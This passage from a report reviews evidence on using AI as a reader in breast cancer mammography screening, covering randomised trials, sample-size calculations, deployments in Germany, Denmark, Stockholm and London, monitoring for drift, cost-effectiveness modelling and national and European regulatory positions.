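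LIBRA, a feasibility study in Leeds, kept both human readers in each group. ISRCTN's *A prospective study to assess the impact and benefits* (2023) explains that in one group the AI system Mia gave a third opinion, which was hidden from the two readers but shown at arbitration. A flag from Mia alone was enough to send a case to arbitration. The researchers mainly wanted to know how often arbitrators agreed with the AI. They expected to include about 6,900 women, with only 50 to 60 cancers among them, too few to compare detection. The registry lists the study as completed but gives no results.

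PEGASUS, another British trial of Mia, comes closer to using AI as an independent reader, though the AI replaces the second human reader only when it and the first reader both judge a mammogram normal. The AI also checks mammograms that this process has passed as normal, and a person reviews any it flags. This combination closely resembles the main workflow that the GEMINI researchers simulated in Scotland, except that in PEGASUS women would actually go without a second human reading. The Health Research Authority's *KMT018 PEGASUS* records a favourable ethics opinion in May 2024 and a planned duration of one year, but it does not describe the variation tested in the second phase. No results appear to have been published by early December 2026.

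| Trial | Reading with AI | Compared with | AI replaces a reader? | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | One or two radiologists, with scores and marks | Two radiologists | No, but fewer humans read | Completed |
| PRISM | One radiologist with AI support | One radiologist | No | No results yet |
| LIBRA | Two people, plus AI at arbitration | Two people | No | Listed as completed, no results |
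| PEGASUS | One person and AI, with a second person unless both say normal | Two people | Partly | No published results |
| EDITH, second-reader arm | One person and AI | Two people | Yes | Recruiting |

The table omits the Swedish trial that offered MRI scans to women whom AI had ranked as high-risk, because that trial randomised the MRI scan rather than how radiologists read the mammogram. AITIC and ScreenTrustCAD did not allocate women at random, although they are sometimes called trials. On this evidence, no completed and published trial has randomised women between double reading and a human paired with an independent AI reader. PEGASUS is the most likely exception if its results are published, though only a partial one.

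### How many women a trial needs

Cancer is so rare in screening that even a sizeable improvement is hard to detect. In the NHS records that Kelly and colleagues studied, double reading found about 8 cancers per 1,000 women. Suppose AI raised this to 9. To have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level, the number of women needed in each arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

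Here p₁ is 0.009 and p₂ is 0.008. The value 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. The first term is 7.84, the term in square brackets is about 0.01686, and the squared difference is 0.000001. The trial would therefore need about 132,000 women per arm, or nearly 400,000 across three arms.

Allocating clinic days instead of individual women raises the number of women needed. Women screened on the same day may share a machine, a radiographer and a neighbourhood, so their results are slightly more alike than those of women chosen at random. To allow for this, statisticians multiply the required sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of women per clinic day and ρ measures how alike their results are. If 50 women attended each day and ρ were 0.002, each arm would need about 145,000 women. EDITH's 220,000 women per arm are enough to cover this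 increase and give a better than 80% chance of success.

The number of women needed also rises steeply as the expected difference shrinks. For the gain that Warren and colleagues observed, from 7.6 to 7.8 per 1,000, the same formula gives about 3 million women per arm, more than Britain screens in a year. Interval cancers are rarer still, and confirming that MASAI's rates of 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 really differ would take almost 600,000 women per arm. British women wait longer between screenings and so have more interval cancers, about 2.9 per 1,000 in the NHS records. EDITH could probably detect a 15% fall from that level but might well miss one of 12%.

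This helps explain why researchers turned to paired studies. ScreenTrustCAD included 55,581 women, and its estimated range for the change in detection was 0% to 9% more cancers. If the researchers had randomised the same number of women to two groups and found equal detection in both, the range would have run from about 22% fewer cancers to 28% more.

### Consent, law and changing software

Such a trial also faces ethical and legal obstacles. Removing the second human reader takes away a safeguard that European guidelines recommend, so researchers need good reason to believe that women will not be harmed. Before 2023, they had to rely mostly on old records and small experiments. MASAI avoided some of these obstacles by keeping radiologists in charge. Lång and colleagues call this a practical way to meet medical and legal requirements, in contrast to the "ethical and legal uncertainties" of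 using AI as a standalone reader. Using AI as an independent reader raises fewer of these problems than standalone AI does, because a person still reads every mammogram, but a missed cancer would still raise the question of who was responsible for the second reading.

Consent is also difficult at this scale. Researchers could hardly explain the options to 660,000 women individually, and those who agreed to take part might differ from those who did not. Both MASAI and EDITH include women unless they opt out, which requires approval from ethics bodies and, in Britain, from advisers on the confidentiality of patient records. An ethical problem would remain even if the evidence in favour of AI were stronger, because it would then be harder to justify giving the control group ordinary double reading.

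The software changes while trials are running. MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its main result in January 2026, so a hospital buying AI now may get a newer version than the one the trial tested. The MASAI team is keeping its mammograms so that researchers can run later versions on them and compare the results with the women's known outcomes. This can show whether a new version scores cancers differently, but not how radiologists would have responded to the new scores.

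### Whether a randomised trial is necessary

Freeman and colleagues called for randomised trials in 2021, and supporters of such trials can cite computer-aided detection, which was adopted without them. Hannah Milch, one of PRISM's leaders, notes that it spread quickly in the early 2000s, UCLA Health reports. Lång and colleagues write that it turned out to increase false alarms and costs and that its use in screening could not be justified. By the time this was known, many clinics used it routinely. Joann Elmore, who also leads PRISM, wants to know whether AI finds more cancers or "just flags more exams that ultimately turn out to be normal".

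Trials also matter for independent readers in particular because the benefit depends on people as much as on software, as the London experiment showed. Even in ScreenTrustCAD, the panel had the second radiologist's opinion. Researchers must remove that radiologist to see how a programme works without one, including whether the remaining reader becomes less careful over the years. Random allocation then lets them compare interval cancers fairly.

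The case against waiting starts from existing evidence. MASAI, a randomised trial, showed that one radiologist with AI can read most mammograms without a large rise in interval cancers. ScreenTrustCAD showed that an AI and one radiologist, with a consensus meeting, find at least about as many cancers as two radiologists. A programme that combined these findings would rely on an inference, but a fairly small one. Gommers and colleagues conclude that AI-supported screening may be considered for use in clinical practice. According to Lund University, Kristina Lång, who leads MASAI, sees few practical barriers and describes integrating the software into existing IT systems as "a rather low bar to get started".

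Delaying the introduction of AI also has drawbacks. Where a service cannot find a second reader, women may wait longer for their results, and the realistic alternative to AI may be worse than properly staffed double reading. A trial that reports interval cancers in 2032 will have tested software from the 2020s. Critics could reasonably argue that a service would learn more by introducing AI carefully, checking its thresholds at every centre and monitoring recalls and interval cancers monthly. Lång and colleagues also regard continuous monitoring as essential, whatever the trials find.

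Monitoring is good at detecting a sudden fault, such as a jump in recalls after a software update. It is much worse at detecting a small rise in interval cancers, because these take years to appear and their number also changes with the women's ages, the machines and the staff. Even a randomised comparison of 105,934 women was compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise in interval cancers. A service that compared this year with the last would have the same statistical uncertainty, and would not know whether something else had changed.

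For cancer detection and workload, a programme could reasonably act on paired studies and MASAI while EDITH is running, provided that it keeps a strong arbitration step. The argument for randomisation is much stronger for interval cancers and overdiagnosis, on which the other designs provide little evidence. Randomisation need not delay AI everywhere until 2032. A service introducing an AI reader can allocate clinic days at random during the first few years, as EDITH does, and women attend their appointments as before. If the service switches every clinic to AI at once, it loses the comparison group and cannot recreate it later.

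## AI readers in routine screening services

Some screening services have introduced AI without randomising women or clinic days. Researchers can compare results from before and after the change, or from mammograms read with and without AI in the same period. Such studies cover many women under ordinary conditions, but the groups may differ in ways unrelated to AI. A Stockholm hospital has replaced one of its two readers with AI, while services in Germany and Denmark use it for decision support and triage.

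### Normal tags and safety alerts in Germany

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analysed the records of 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. In the study, called PRAIM, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and a consensus conference discussed it if either found something suspicious. For every mammogram, each radiologist could choose between the usual display software and an AI-supported viewer made by the Berlin company Vara.

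The AI viewer tagged the least suspicious mammograms, about 60%, as "normal", and radiologists saw this tag in their worklist before opening the images. It also selected the most suspicious 1.5%. Radiologists first read these without help, and if they called one normal, an alert outlined the suspicious area and prompted them to reconsider. The remaining mammograms had neither a tag nor an alert.

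The researchers put a woman in the AI group if at least one of her radiologists had used the AI viewer. Among the 260,739 women in this group, 3,959 mammograms were suspicious enough for an alert, and the alert appeared for the 2,233 that a radiologist had called normal. Radiologists changed their minds about 1,077 of these, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. The other radiologist might have flagged some of the same women, so Eisemann and colleagues overstate the result when they write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed.

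| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cancers per 1,000, as counted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers per 1,000, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recall rate, as counted | 4.45% | 3.84% |
| Recall rate, adjusted | 3.74% | 3.83% |

After adjustment, cancer detection was 17.6% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), and recalls were about the same. The adjustment was necessary because the AI group had more than its share of easy cases. Some radiologists read the mammograms tagged normal in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched because the AI viewer at first lacked a synchronised zoom, and because consensus conferences ran more smoothly when everyone had made their notes in the same program.

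The researchers discovered this during the study and changed their analysis plan. They adjusted for which radiologists had read a mammogram and whether the AI had tagged it normal, and gave the most weight to mammograms that were about equally likely to be in either group. But the adjustment treated all mammograms without a normal tag alike. Of these, 3.7% in the AI group and 3.3% in the control group were suspicious enough for an alert, so the AI group may have had more cancers to find. Differences between sites, which the adjustment does cover, could also explain this gap.

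As a check, the researchers applied the same method to a placebo intervention that should have had no effect. The estimated difference was 0.8%, but the range was wide, from about 10% fewer cancers to 12% more, so bias could explain much of the gain. PRAIM is reasonable evidence that this kind of support increases detection, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

About 0.6 of the additional cancer detected per 1,000 women was in situ. Detection of invasive cancers rose by 8%, which could be due to chance, and detection of the highest-grade invasive cancers fell by 29%. Interval cancer rates would help interpret this pattern, but measuring them requires two to three years of follow-up.

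The normal tag may also have made radiologists less careful. They found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged mammograms in the AI group (0.13 per 1,000) and 25 among 107,164 in the control group (0.23 per 1,000). With only 45 cancers in total, the gap could be due to chance or to differences between sites. In the AI group, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on tagged mammograms and 67 seconds on the others. The researchers could not time readings in the control group, so they could not show how much time AI saved.

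Eisemann and colleagues also recalculated the results as if nobody had read the mammograms tagged normal. Detection was still 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls were 15% lower. This calculation subtracts the 20 cancers that radiologists found in those mammograms, but it cannot account for any that both they and the AI missed. Alexander Katalinic, one of the study's leaders, told Inside Precision Medicine that AI should be able to replace at least one reader, though perhaps only for mammograms tagged normal. Vara's chief technology officer co-wrote the study, and Vara's *PRAIM* reports that 40% of Germany's screening centres use the company's software.

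### Single reading of low-risk mammograms in Denmark

Denmark's Capital Region, around Copenhagen, introduced the AI system Transpara in November 2021. One experienced radiologist reads the mammograms that Transpara scores as low-risk, and two read the rest with the AI's help. *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening* (Vejborg, 2026) calls the AI the "first reader" of the low-risk group. In practice the AI performs triage, because it has already passed every mammogram in that group as normal and cannot flag one that the radiologist overlooks. Radiologists make every final decision, according to the University of Copenhagen's *AI successfully helps detecting more breast cancers around Danish capital*.

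Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues, in *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening*, compared about a year of screening before AI was introduced with about a year after.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Women | 60,751 | 58,246 |
| Cancers per 1,000 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Recall rate | 3.09% | 2.46% |
| Invasive share of cancers | 84.9% | 79.6% |
| Median time since last screening | 845 days | 993 days |

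With AI, radiologists made 33.5% fewer readings, found more cancers and recalled fewer women. But women in the AI period had gone about five months longer since their last screening, which gave tumours more time to grow. Vejborg, who heads the region's programme, compared women with similar gaps between screenings. Among those last screened 2.33 to 2.66 years earlier, detection rose from 6.4 to 9.6 cancers per 1,000 women, so the longer gap probably does not explain the whole increase.

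Much of the fall in recalls may have been a return to normal. The region recalled 3.09% of women just before AI was introduced, which was unusually high. In the previous screening round, before the comparison began, it had recalled 2.5%.

In May 2022, the programme raised the cut-off for single reading from a score of 5 to 7. By the end of the year, radiologists had single-read 53,438 low-risk mammograms. They recalled 215 of the women, and 14 had cancer. All 14 tumours were new or had changed since an earlier mammogram, which only the radiologists could see. If no radiologist had read these mammograms, screening would have missed one cancer for every 3,800 women in the group.

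Vejborg estimates that examining one recalled woman takes as much time as 30 to 50 single readings. AI saved 38,977 readings in the period Lauritzen and colleagues studied. If the recall rate had risen by one percentage point instead of falling, the additional examinations would have taken up 45% to 75% of the time saved. An independent reader that sends more women for tests could therefore take up much of the time it saves radiologists on reading.

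The researchers followed some women for only 180 days. An editorial quoted in RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload* points out that this is too short to measure missed cancers. In February 2026, Vejborg still listed interval cancers as the next results.

### A Stockholm hospital with one radiologist and AI

Capio S:t Göran Hospital, which had hosted ScreenTrustCAD, replaced one of the two radiologists who read each mammogram with Lunit's software in June 2023. According to AuntMinnie's *AI successful in replacing radiologist in double-reading settings* (2024), the remaining radiologist cannot see the AI's result while reading, so the AI is a fully independent reader. Radiologists still decide whom to recall.

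Karin Dembrower, the hospital's senior breast radiologist, presented the first results at a conference in December 2024. Imaging Technology News (2024) reports the periods she compared, and AuntMinnie reports most of the figures.

| | Two radiologists, July 2018–March 2019 | One radiologist and AI, July 2023–March 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Women | 16,217 | 26,629 |
| Flagged by a reader | 7.4% | 8.7% |
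| Recalled | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| Cancers found | 93 | 154 |
| Cancers per 1,000, as presented | 4.8 | 5.5 |
| Cancers per 1,000, from the counts | 5.7 | 5.8 |

The presented rates show a 15% rise in detection, but the counts show almost none. Other figures from the presentation don't resolve this discrepancy, because the share of flagged women who had cancer fits the counts, while the share of recalled women who had cancer fits the presented rates. With so few cancers, even a 15% rise could be due to chance. The two periods are also nearly five years apart, with a pandemic in between, so other changes at the hospital could have affected the results.

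Dembrower gave newer figures in September 2025. Nicholls's *One AI, one radiologist* reports them as a 12.2% rise in detection and a 26% fall in recalls, but does not give the underlying counts. The practical benefits are easier to believe. Reading time fell by 36%, radiologists stopped working evenings and weekends, and the wait for a clinical mammogram fell from five or six weeks to zero. Capio S:t Göran also says it has become easier to attract radiologists.

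Dembrower expected results on interval cancers by June 2025, but the hospital does not appear to have published them by early December 2026. These results would be especially useful because, after the change, there was no second radiologist to find cancers that the AI and the first reader had missed. The hospital's experience so far shows that a service can run this way without a visible drop in detection, but it does not rule out a moderate rise in missed cancers.

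### Google's system on live mammograms in London

Before an AI system replaces a reader, a service can run it on new mammograms without letting its results affect care. Kelly and colleagues did this with Google's system, which had found more cancers than first readers in old NHS records. They ran it at 12 sites belonging to two London screening services between November 2023 and February 2024, while staff read the mammograms as usual. They analysed 9,266 of the 10,878 women's cases.

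The connection between the screening services and Google's cloud system worked well. A computer at each service looked up new clinic lists, removed identifying details from the images and sent the images to the cloud. The AI typically finished reading them 18 minutes after the examination, whereas the first human reading came about two days later.

The thresholds Kelly and colleagues had set using mammograms from around 2016 did not work well. After two weeks, the AI was flagging far more women than the first readers were.

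| Recall rate | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| First reader, initial period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| AI, initial threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First reader, after the reset | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| AI, new threshold | 6.7% | 10.0% |

The researchers wanted the AI's recall rate to be no more than two percentage points above the first reader's, and arbitrations to stay below 2.5 times their usual number, so they raised both thresholds. The AI then just met the recall target at the first service, but at the second its recall rate was still 5.3 points above the human reader's. If the AI's decisions had counted there, arbitrators would have had far more work than planned, even with the higher threshold.

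Kelly and colleagues attribute the problem to *drift*, a change over time in the images or the women that makes an AI system behave differently. The services had introduced newer X-ray machines, and human readers had become more reluctant to recall healthy women. The mix of cases had also changed between the two periods.

The AI still ranked women about as well as before, with an AUC of 0.98 on both old and new mammograms. If the scores of all women rise together, their order stays the same, but more of them cross a fixed threshold. A new threshold can correct this. If the scores of women with and without cancer start to overlap more, no threshold can restore the lost accuracy, and the developer may have to retrain the system. The AUC of 0.98 counts only cancers that doctors found within three months, so it cannot show whether the AI had become worse at finding cancers that human readers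 miss.

### Why drift is hard to see

The London team noticed the problem quickly because it affected the recall rate. A fall in sensitivity takes much longer to detect, since only about 8 women in 1,000 have a cancer that screening finds.

In a service that screens 600 women a week and finds about five cancers, a fault that reduced the share of cancers the AI flags from 90% to 80% would cause it to miss about one a week instead of one every two weeks. To have an 80% chance of detecting this change at the usual 5% significance level, the service would need about 85 cancers, which would take almost 18 weeks and 10,700 women. A rise in the AI's recall rate from 5% to 7% would be detectable after about 1,000 women, in less than two weeks.

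Even the 18-week figure depends on someone finding the cancers the AI misses. In Britain, where women are screened every three years, a cancer missed by both the AI and one human reader may not be found until the next screening.

Recall rates give a faster but crude warning of problems. In London, they varied widely from week to week, for human readers as well as the AI. They also rise when a clinic sees many women attending for the first time, whom human readers recall more often. A fault that lowers all the AI's scores reduces recalls, which could look like an improvement. Kelly and colleagues recommend tracking several measures over different periods, including rolling averages. They also found that two months of data from two services was too little to check whether the AI worked equally well for different groups of women.

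### Different machines and new software

In the old NHS records, Google's system flagged many more women screened on a newer Hologic model than on the older one. Such differences between machines are likely to matter across the country. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* covers 498 machines, the majority of those in the British screening programme. It found that the machines differ in their image-processing software versions, dose levels and physical parts, and many of these differences can change how an image looks. The audit did not test whether they change an AI's results.

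Training images also tend to come from older machines than those in clinics. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* describes a collection in which a single software configuration of the older Hologic model accounts for 45.8% of examinations, while version 1.9 of the newer model accounts for 5.6%. Such a collection gives an AI far more images from the machines that services are replacing than from newer ones. In Karolinska Institutet's *More cases of breast cancer can be found* (2023), Fredrik Strand, who led ScreenTrustCAD, advises hospitals to choose a system tested on images from their own type of machine.

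The AI also changes over time. Vara's product was updated ten times during PRAIM, and three of those updates changed the AI models, so the study's results are an average over several versions. Denmark tested Transpara 1.7.0 on old records before introducing it, and by February 2026 was using version 2.1.0-B. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* cites an earlier comparison of two successive versions of a mammography system, in which the newer version was more sensitive than human readers. A better version can still disrupt a service if it flags more women at the old threshold.

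A service can reduce this risk by running the new version on stored mammograms with known outcomes, then on new mammograms without acting on its results. Kelly and colleagues also want regulators to use predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer specifies in advance what it may change and how it will test the changes.

### Mammograms the AI cannot read

Google's system rejected examinations with implants or with missing or additional views, as well as images below a minimum size. *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026) reports that about 8.7% of cases in the London arbitration experiment still needed two human readers for such reasons. In the live deployment, the researchers left out 15% of cases, though some of these were excluded for other reasons, such as the woman being in high-risk screening.

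One of the checks depended on the first reader, who marked mammograms that needed repeating because of poor quality. The AI was meant to skip these, but it usually processed the images long before the first reader saw them. A service that relied on the AI would have to withdraw the AI's result if a reader later rejected the images.

A service using an AI reader would also need a reliable way to send mammograms the AI could not read to a second person. At the time of the study, the NHS's screening software could not record an AI's verdict automatically, and it required a reason for each recall, which the AI did not give. Eight of the nine services the researchers interviewed used paper worksheets to show which reading came next. An AI cannot mark these worksheets, so staff could mistake a mammogram it had rejected for one it had passed. The services nevertheless valued paper as a safeguard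 against sending women the wrong result.

If the whole AI system fails, human readers have to take over. A short failure matters little, because mammograms already wait about two days for their first reading. In a service that screens 600 women a week, a week without AI would add only 5.5 to 8 hours of work, based on the European Commission's estimate of 33 to 48 seconds per reading. But if the service does not replace readers who leave, or the remaining ones read much less often, it may no longer have enough qualified people to return to double reading at short notice.

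### Monitoring an independent reader

A service that uses AI only to support two human readers can compare the AI's marks with both readers' decisions on every mammogram. If AI replaces one of the readers, the service can compare it only with the remaining reader, and nobody looks again at the mammograms that both pass as normal.

A service would learn little by having a second person read a random sample of those mammograms. In ScreenTrustCAD, eight of the cancers were flagged only by the second radiologist, about one per 7,000 women. At that rate, a service that reread 3,000 mammograms a year would find one additional cancer about every two years. Services would have to pool their results by machine and software version to see a pattern. Kelly and colleagues call for central oversight and independent monitoring platforms. In PRAIM, the manufacturer monitored the AI.

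An AI used as an independent reader also needs recall-rate limits, agreed in advance, at which staff stop using its verdicts. Too many marks from a decision aid are mainly a nuisance that readers can ignore, but too many flags from an independent reader immediately create arbitrations, and too few may mean missed cancers. The limits should cover unusually low recall rates as well as high ones and be set separately for each type of machine. Staff should also track how many of the AI's flags arbitrators dismiss.

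A service should store the AI's score, threshold and software version for every woman. If she develops an interval cancer, staff can then check whether the AI flagged her mammogram, whether the human reader did, and whether the current software version would. These records matter less when the AI is only a decision aid, because two named people have each recorded their own verdict.

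## Cost models and official decisions on replacing human readers

Replacing a reader with AI saves staff time but adds the costs of software, monitoring and extra arbitrations. In a British economic model published in May 2026, replacing both readers was the best value for money. Neither Britain's screening advisers nor the European Commission recommends replacing even one reader.

### Four ways of reading in a simulated programme

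*Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* (Hill and Roadevin, 2026) simulated 100,000 women from their first NHS screening invitation at 50 until death. In the model, about 9% of women develop breast cancer between 50 and 74. Each of these women has an age at which a mammogram could first show the tumour and a later age at which it would cause symptoms. If screening finds the cancer between those ages, the cancer is usually at an earlier stage, so the woman is more likely to survive and her treatment costs less. Women are invited every three years until they reach 71, and some do not attend.

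The model measures health in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), where a year in full health counts as 1 and a year in poorer health as less. It values each QALY at £20,000 and subtracts the costs, so the four strategies can be ranked by a single sum of money. The table shows changes per woman invited, compared with two human readers, and totals for all 100,000 women.

| Strategy | Change in QALYs | Change in lifetime cost | Cancers found at screening | Breast cancer deaths |
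|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Two humans | – | – | 4,621 | 1,545 |
| One human and AI | +0.00019 | −£31 | 4,840 | 1,506 |
| AI only | +0.00009 | −£160 | 4,698 | 1,535 |
| Two humans and AI | +0.00023 | +£73 | 4,860 | 1,491 |

In the model, AI-only reading had a 100% probability of being the best value. Adding AI to two human readers prevented the most deaths, but each additional QALY cost about £317,000, almost 16 times the model's cost-effectiveness threshold. If a programme rules out AI-only reading, one human reader with AI has an 88% probability of being the best value.

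The health differences are tiny. A gain of 0.00009 QALYs is about 47 minutes of healthy life per woman invited, and the gain from two humans and AI is about two hours. AI-only reading would save £26 million over the lifetimes of the 163,016 women who received their first invitation in 2024. For comparison, the whole programme cost £199 million in 2024/25. Hill and Roadevin warn that a model including women of all ages would probably give a different total.

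### What the AI-only result depends on

Hill and Roadevin estimated the accuracy of all three AI strategies from ScreenTrustCAD, the Stockholm study. They applied the study's proportional changes in accuracy to British figures for women of the same age and breast density.

For AI alone, those changes still depended on radiologists, who decided at the Stockholm consensus meeting which of the women flagged by the AI to recall. Hill and Roadevin nevertheless describe the strategy as fully replacing both human readers.

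The model is also more favourable to AI than the study was. With AI alone, 2% fewer cancers were found than with two radiologists in Stockholm, but 1.7% more are found in the model. The article does not explain the reversal, which could come from chance in the simulation or from how the researchers combined the Swedish and British figures. For one human with AI, the results are similar, with increases of 4.7% in the model and 4.4% in the study.

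The estimated health effect of AI-only reading ranges from a loss of 0.00077 QALYs per woman to a gain of 0.00094, so it could leave women better or worse off. It still ranks first because it saves £160 per woman, while the estimated health gain is worth only £1.80 at £20,000 per QALY. AI-only reading leads the next-best strategy by £126 per woman, so it would stay first unless its health effect were worse than estimated by more than 0.0063 QALYs per woman, 70 times the reported gain.

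AI would still cost less than double reading even if it caused many more false alarms. Suppose a British service recalled every woman the AI flagged. In Stockholm, that would have nearly doubled recalls, and a similar increase in Britain would raise the recall rate from about 4% to about 8%. If each additional woman had an ultrasound and a biopsy at the model's prices, the extra tests would cost about £18 per screening. In the model, two human readings cost £50 and AI costs £6, so the service would still save about £26 per screening, but twice as many women would have the worry of a recall.

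The result depends much more on the cost of a human reading, which is £25.11 in the model. At 50 readings an hour, the pace Lång and colleagues assumed, readings would cost more than £1,250 an hour. The average radiologist in the model earns £113,962 a year, or about £71 an hour over 1,600 working hours, which would make a reading cost £1.42. Hill and Roadevin adjusted their figure for staff mix, workload and arbitration, and employing a reader costs more than the time spent at the screen, but the gap is still hard to explain. Two readings at £25.11 for each of the 1.95 million mammograms taken in 2023–24 would cost £98 million, about half of the programme's spending.

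In the model, AI costs £5.91 per screening, made up of £2.02 for the licence and £3.89 for computer systems and oversight. Leaving aside arbitration and any change in recalls, replacing one reader saves money only if a reading costs more than £5.91, and replacing both only if it costs more than £2.96. If a reading actually cost £1.42, AI would cost more than both readers together, although it could still help a service that cannot find enough staff.

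The cost of AI is the only cost that Hill and Roadevin report testing separately. AI-only reading still ranked first when they doubled it. However, they report a higher net benefit for that test than for the main analysis. A higher cost cannot increase net benefit, so the figure is either a mistake or from a different run of the model. The licence price is for a different product and comes from *Artificial intelligence in mammography* (2021), a briefing by NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the NHS. The briefing lists one product at £0.60 to £3.00 per examination and another at £25,000 to £45,000 as a one-off purchase.

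The model also assumes that cancers found with AI have the same mix of stages and the same rate of overdiagnosis as those found by people. In MASAI and the Córdoba trial, many of the additional cancers were in situ or slow-growing. If some were harmless, the model overstates the health gain and leaves out the cost of treating them. Hill and Roadevin call for research on this and write that AI's advantages "remain largely theoretical" until British services have tested it in practice.

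The results give stronger support for pairing AI with one reader than for using AI alone, because the estimated health gain for the pair is clearly above zero. Whether either option would save money is uncertain until someone establishes the actual cost of a reading.

### The UK committee's decision

The UK National Screening Committee, which had commissioned the review by Freeman and colleagues, announced in September 2021 that there was not enough evidence to recommend AI in breast screening. The committee explained in its *Evidence summary on the use of artificial intelligence for mammographic image analysis*, dated 4 November 2021, that AI might either reduce or increase workload, recalls and missed cancers. There were no good British studies, no prospective comparisons of whole screening pathways, and little information on how readers would respond to AI or how well it worked for different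 ethnic groups.

Prospective studies abroad and the arbitration experiment in London have since filled some of these gaps. But nobody has yet published a prospective comparison of double reading with AI as the second reader in a British service. EDITH is meant to provide that comparison.

During a public consultation, one respondent suggested introducing AI gradually, first for triage and later as a second reader. The committee thought this was unlikely to work, because each use raises different problems and needs its own studies. By that reasoning, MASAI's results would not be enough to approve an independent reader. The committee also considered an early version of the study by Sharma and colleagues, which simulated AI as an independent reader. The committee's reviewers thought some of the simulation's assumptions were inappropriate and that the study would not have changed their conclusions.

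The UK National Screening Committee's *More work to do before we know if AI is safe* (2021) gives three examples of a sufficient benefit from AI: replacing scarce experts, being more cost-effective, or finding more early cancers without unnecessary tests. An AI reader that matched a human reader and saved staff time could therefore win approval without finding more cancers.

The 2021 paper suggested another review within one to three years. In May 2023, the UK National Screening Committee (2023) invited researchers to apply to lead a prospective study of AI in breast screening. The committee does not appear to have made a new decision by early December 2026, so its 2021 position still stands. Elisabetta Giannotti, a breast imaging researcher, told AuntMinnieEurope that the British programme needs strong evidence, especially from the UK, because it has national standards and any change has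 to work across the whole country.

### European guidelines and national rules

As of 10 July 2026, the European Commission still advised keeping two readers when using AI. Its expert panel met to decide on this in July 2023, according to the Commission's list of meetings. ScreenTrustCAD and MASAI had not yet published results, so the panel's rating of the evidence as "very low" certainty is a poor guide to how strong the evidence is now.

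The guidelines also suggest that each reader should read between 3,500 and 11,000 mammograms a year, which could complicate a switch to AI. A service that screens 30,000 women a year needs 60,000 readings under double reading, enough for 17 people to reach the minimum. If AI took over half of the readings, only eight people could reach it, leaving fewer to fall back on if the AI failed. With AI alone, radiologists would read only the flagged mammograms, and most would find it hard to reach the minimum.

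National bodies can adapt the European recommendations. The European Commission's *European breast cancer guidelines* lists an Italian adaptation for AI, and I3P's *Breast screening* (2026) dates the new Italian guidelines to the end of 2025. Their advice, which includes not using AI as the second reader, is not binding. Paola Mantellini, who coordinates Italy's National Screening Observatory, told Il Sole 24 Ore that health professionals need to measure how accurate the systems are in their own services.

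According to AuntMinnieEurope, the Dutch Health Council advised in March 2024 that AI could support readers and help estimate women's risk, and that preparations should begin. Germany's screening rules are more than 20 years old and do not forbid extra examinations, so many radiologists already use AI without being paid for it. Work is under way to include AI in the rules, which would also allow payment.

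| Place or body | Date | Position or practice |
|---|---|---|
| UK National Screening Committee | November 2021 | Does not recommend AI |
| European Commission | Decided July 2023, unchanged in July 2026 | Two readers supported by AI, not one |
| Netherlands, Health Council | March 2024 | Prepare to use AI as support |
| Italy, ten scientific societies | End of 2025 | AI may choose between one and two readers, but should not replace the second |
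| Germany | Rule change in preparation | Radiologists may use AI, but two still read |
| Denmark, Capital Region | Since November 2021 | One radiologist reads low-risk mammograms |
| Stockholm, Capio S:t Göran | Since June 2023 | AI replaces one of two readers |

The last two rows describe a region and a hospital. No national programme appears to have changed its rules to let AI provide one of the two required readings.

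### What device approvals cover

An AI product needs regulatory approval before a hospital can buy it for patient care, usually a CE mark in Europe or clearance from the Food and Drug Administration in the United States. Approval applies to the manufacturer's stated purpose. It does not mean a screening programme has agreed to replace a reader.

Transpara's manufacturer says the product is approved only as a reading aid. This statement is credible because the company would benefit from a broader approval. A screening service that copied the Córdoba strategy and left two-thirds of mammograms unread by humans would go beyond that approved use. In the United States, where one radiologist reads each mammogram, an approval of this kind rules out replacing that radiologist.

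Other products may have different approvals. Kicky van Leeuwen, who founded a register of medical AI products, told AuntMinnieEurope that 20 AI products for breast imaging have a CE mark, 16 of them for mammography. A service that wants to use AI as an independent reader has to check the stated purpose of the exact product and version it plans to use. General claims about what AI can do don't establish what regulators have approved. For example, DenseBreast-info's *Mammography AI Screening Tools, Comparative Tables* tells American patients that AI can replace a second radiologist in countries that require two.

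### Radiologists' bodies and individual researchers

The European Society of Breast Imaging sees AI as an aid for now but expects it to take on a larger role. Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025) write in the society's recommendations, in *ESR Essentials*, that using AI should be optional and that radiologists may overrule it without explaining why in their report. They add that AI could "at least partly replace one of the readers" in double reading, provided that services closely monitor recalls, biopsies and cancer detection.

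These two positions are hard to reconcile. If one radiologist could ignore the AI's flag without arbitration, the AI would be providing decision support and the programme would have gone from double to single reading.

Britain's Royal College of Radiologists (RCR) wants the NHS to adopt AI but does not expect it to end the staff shortage soon. In a college announcement before a conference, its then president, Katharine Halliday, urged the country to "urgently embrace" AI. In the *RCR response to the DHSC’s announcement of funding for EDITH*, published the same week, she welcomed the funding for the trial but insisted on expert oversight. When recruitment began in November 2026, the college again welcomed the trial, but not as a quick fix.

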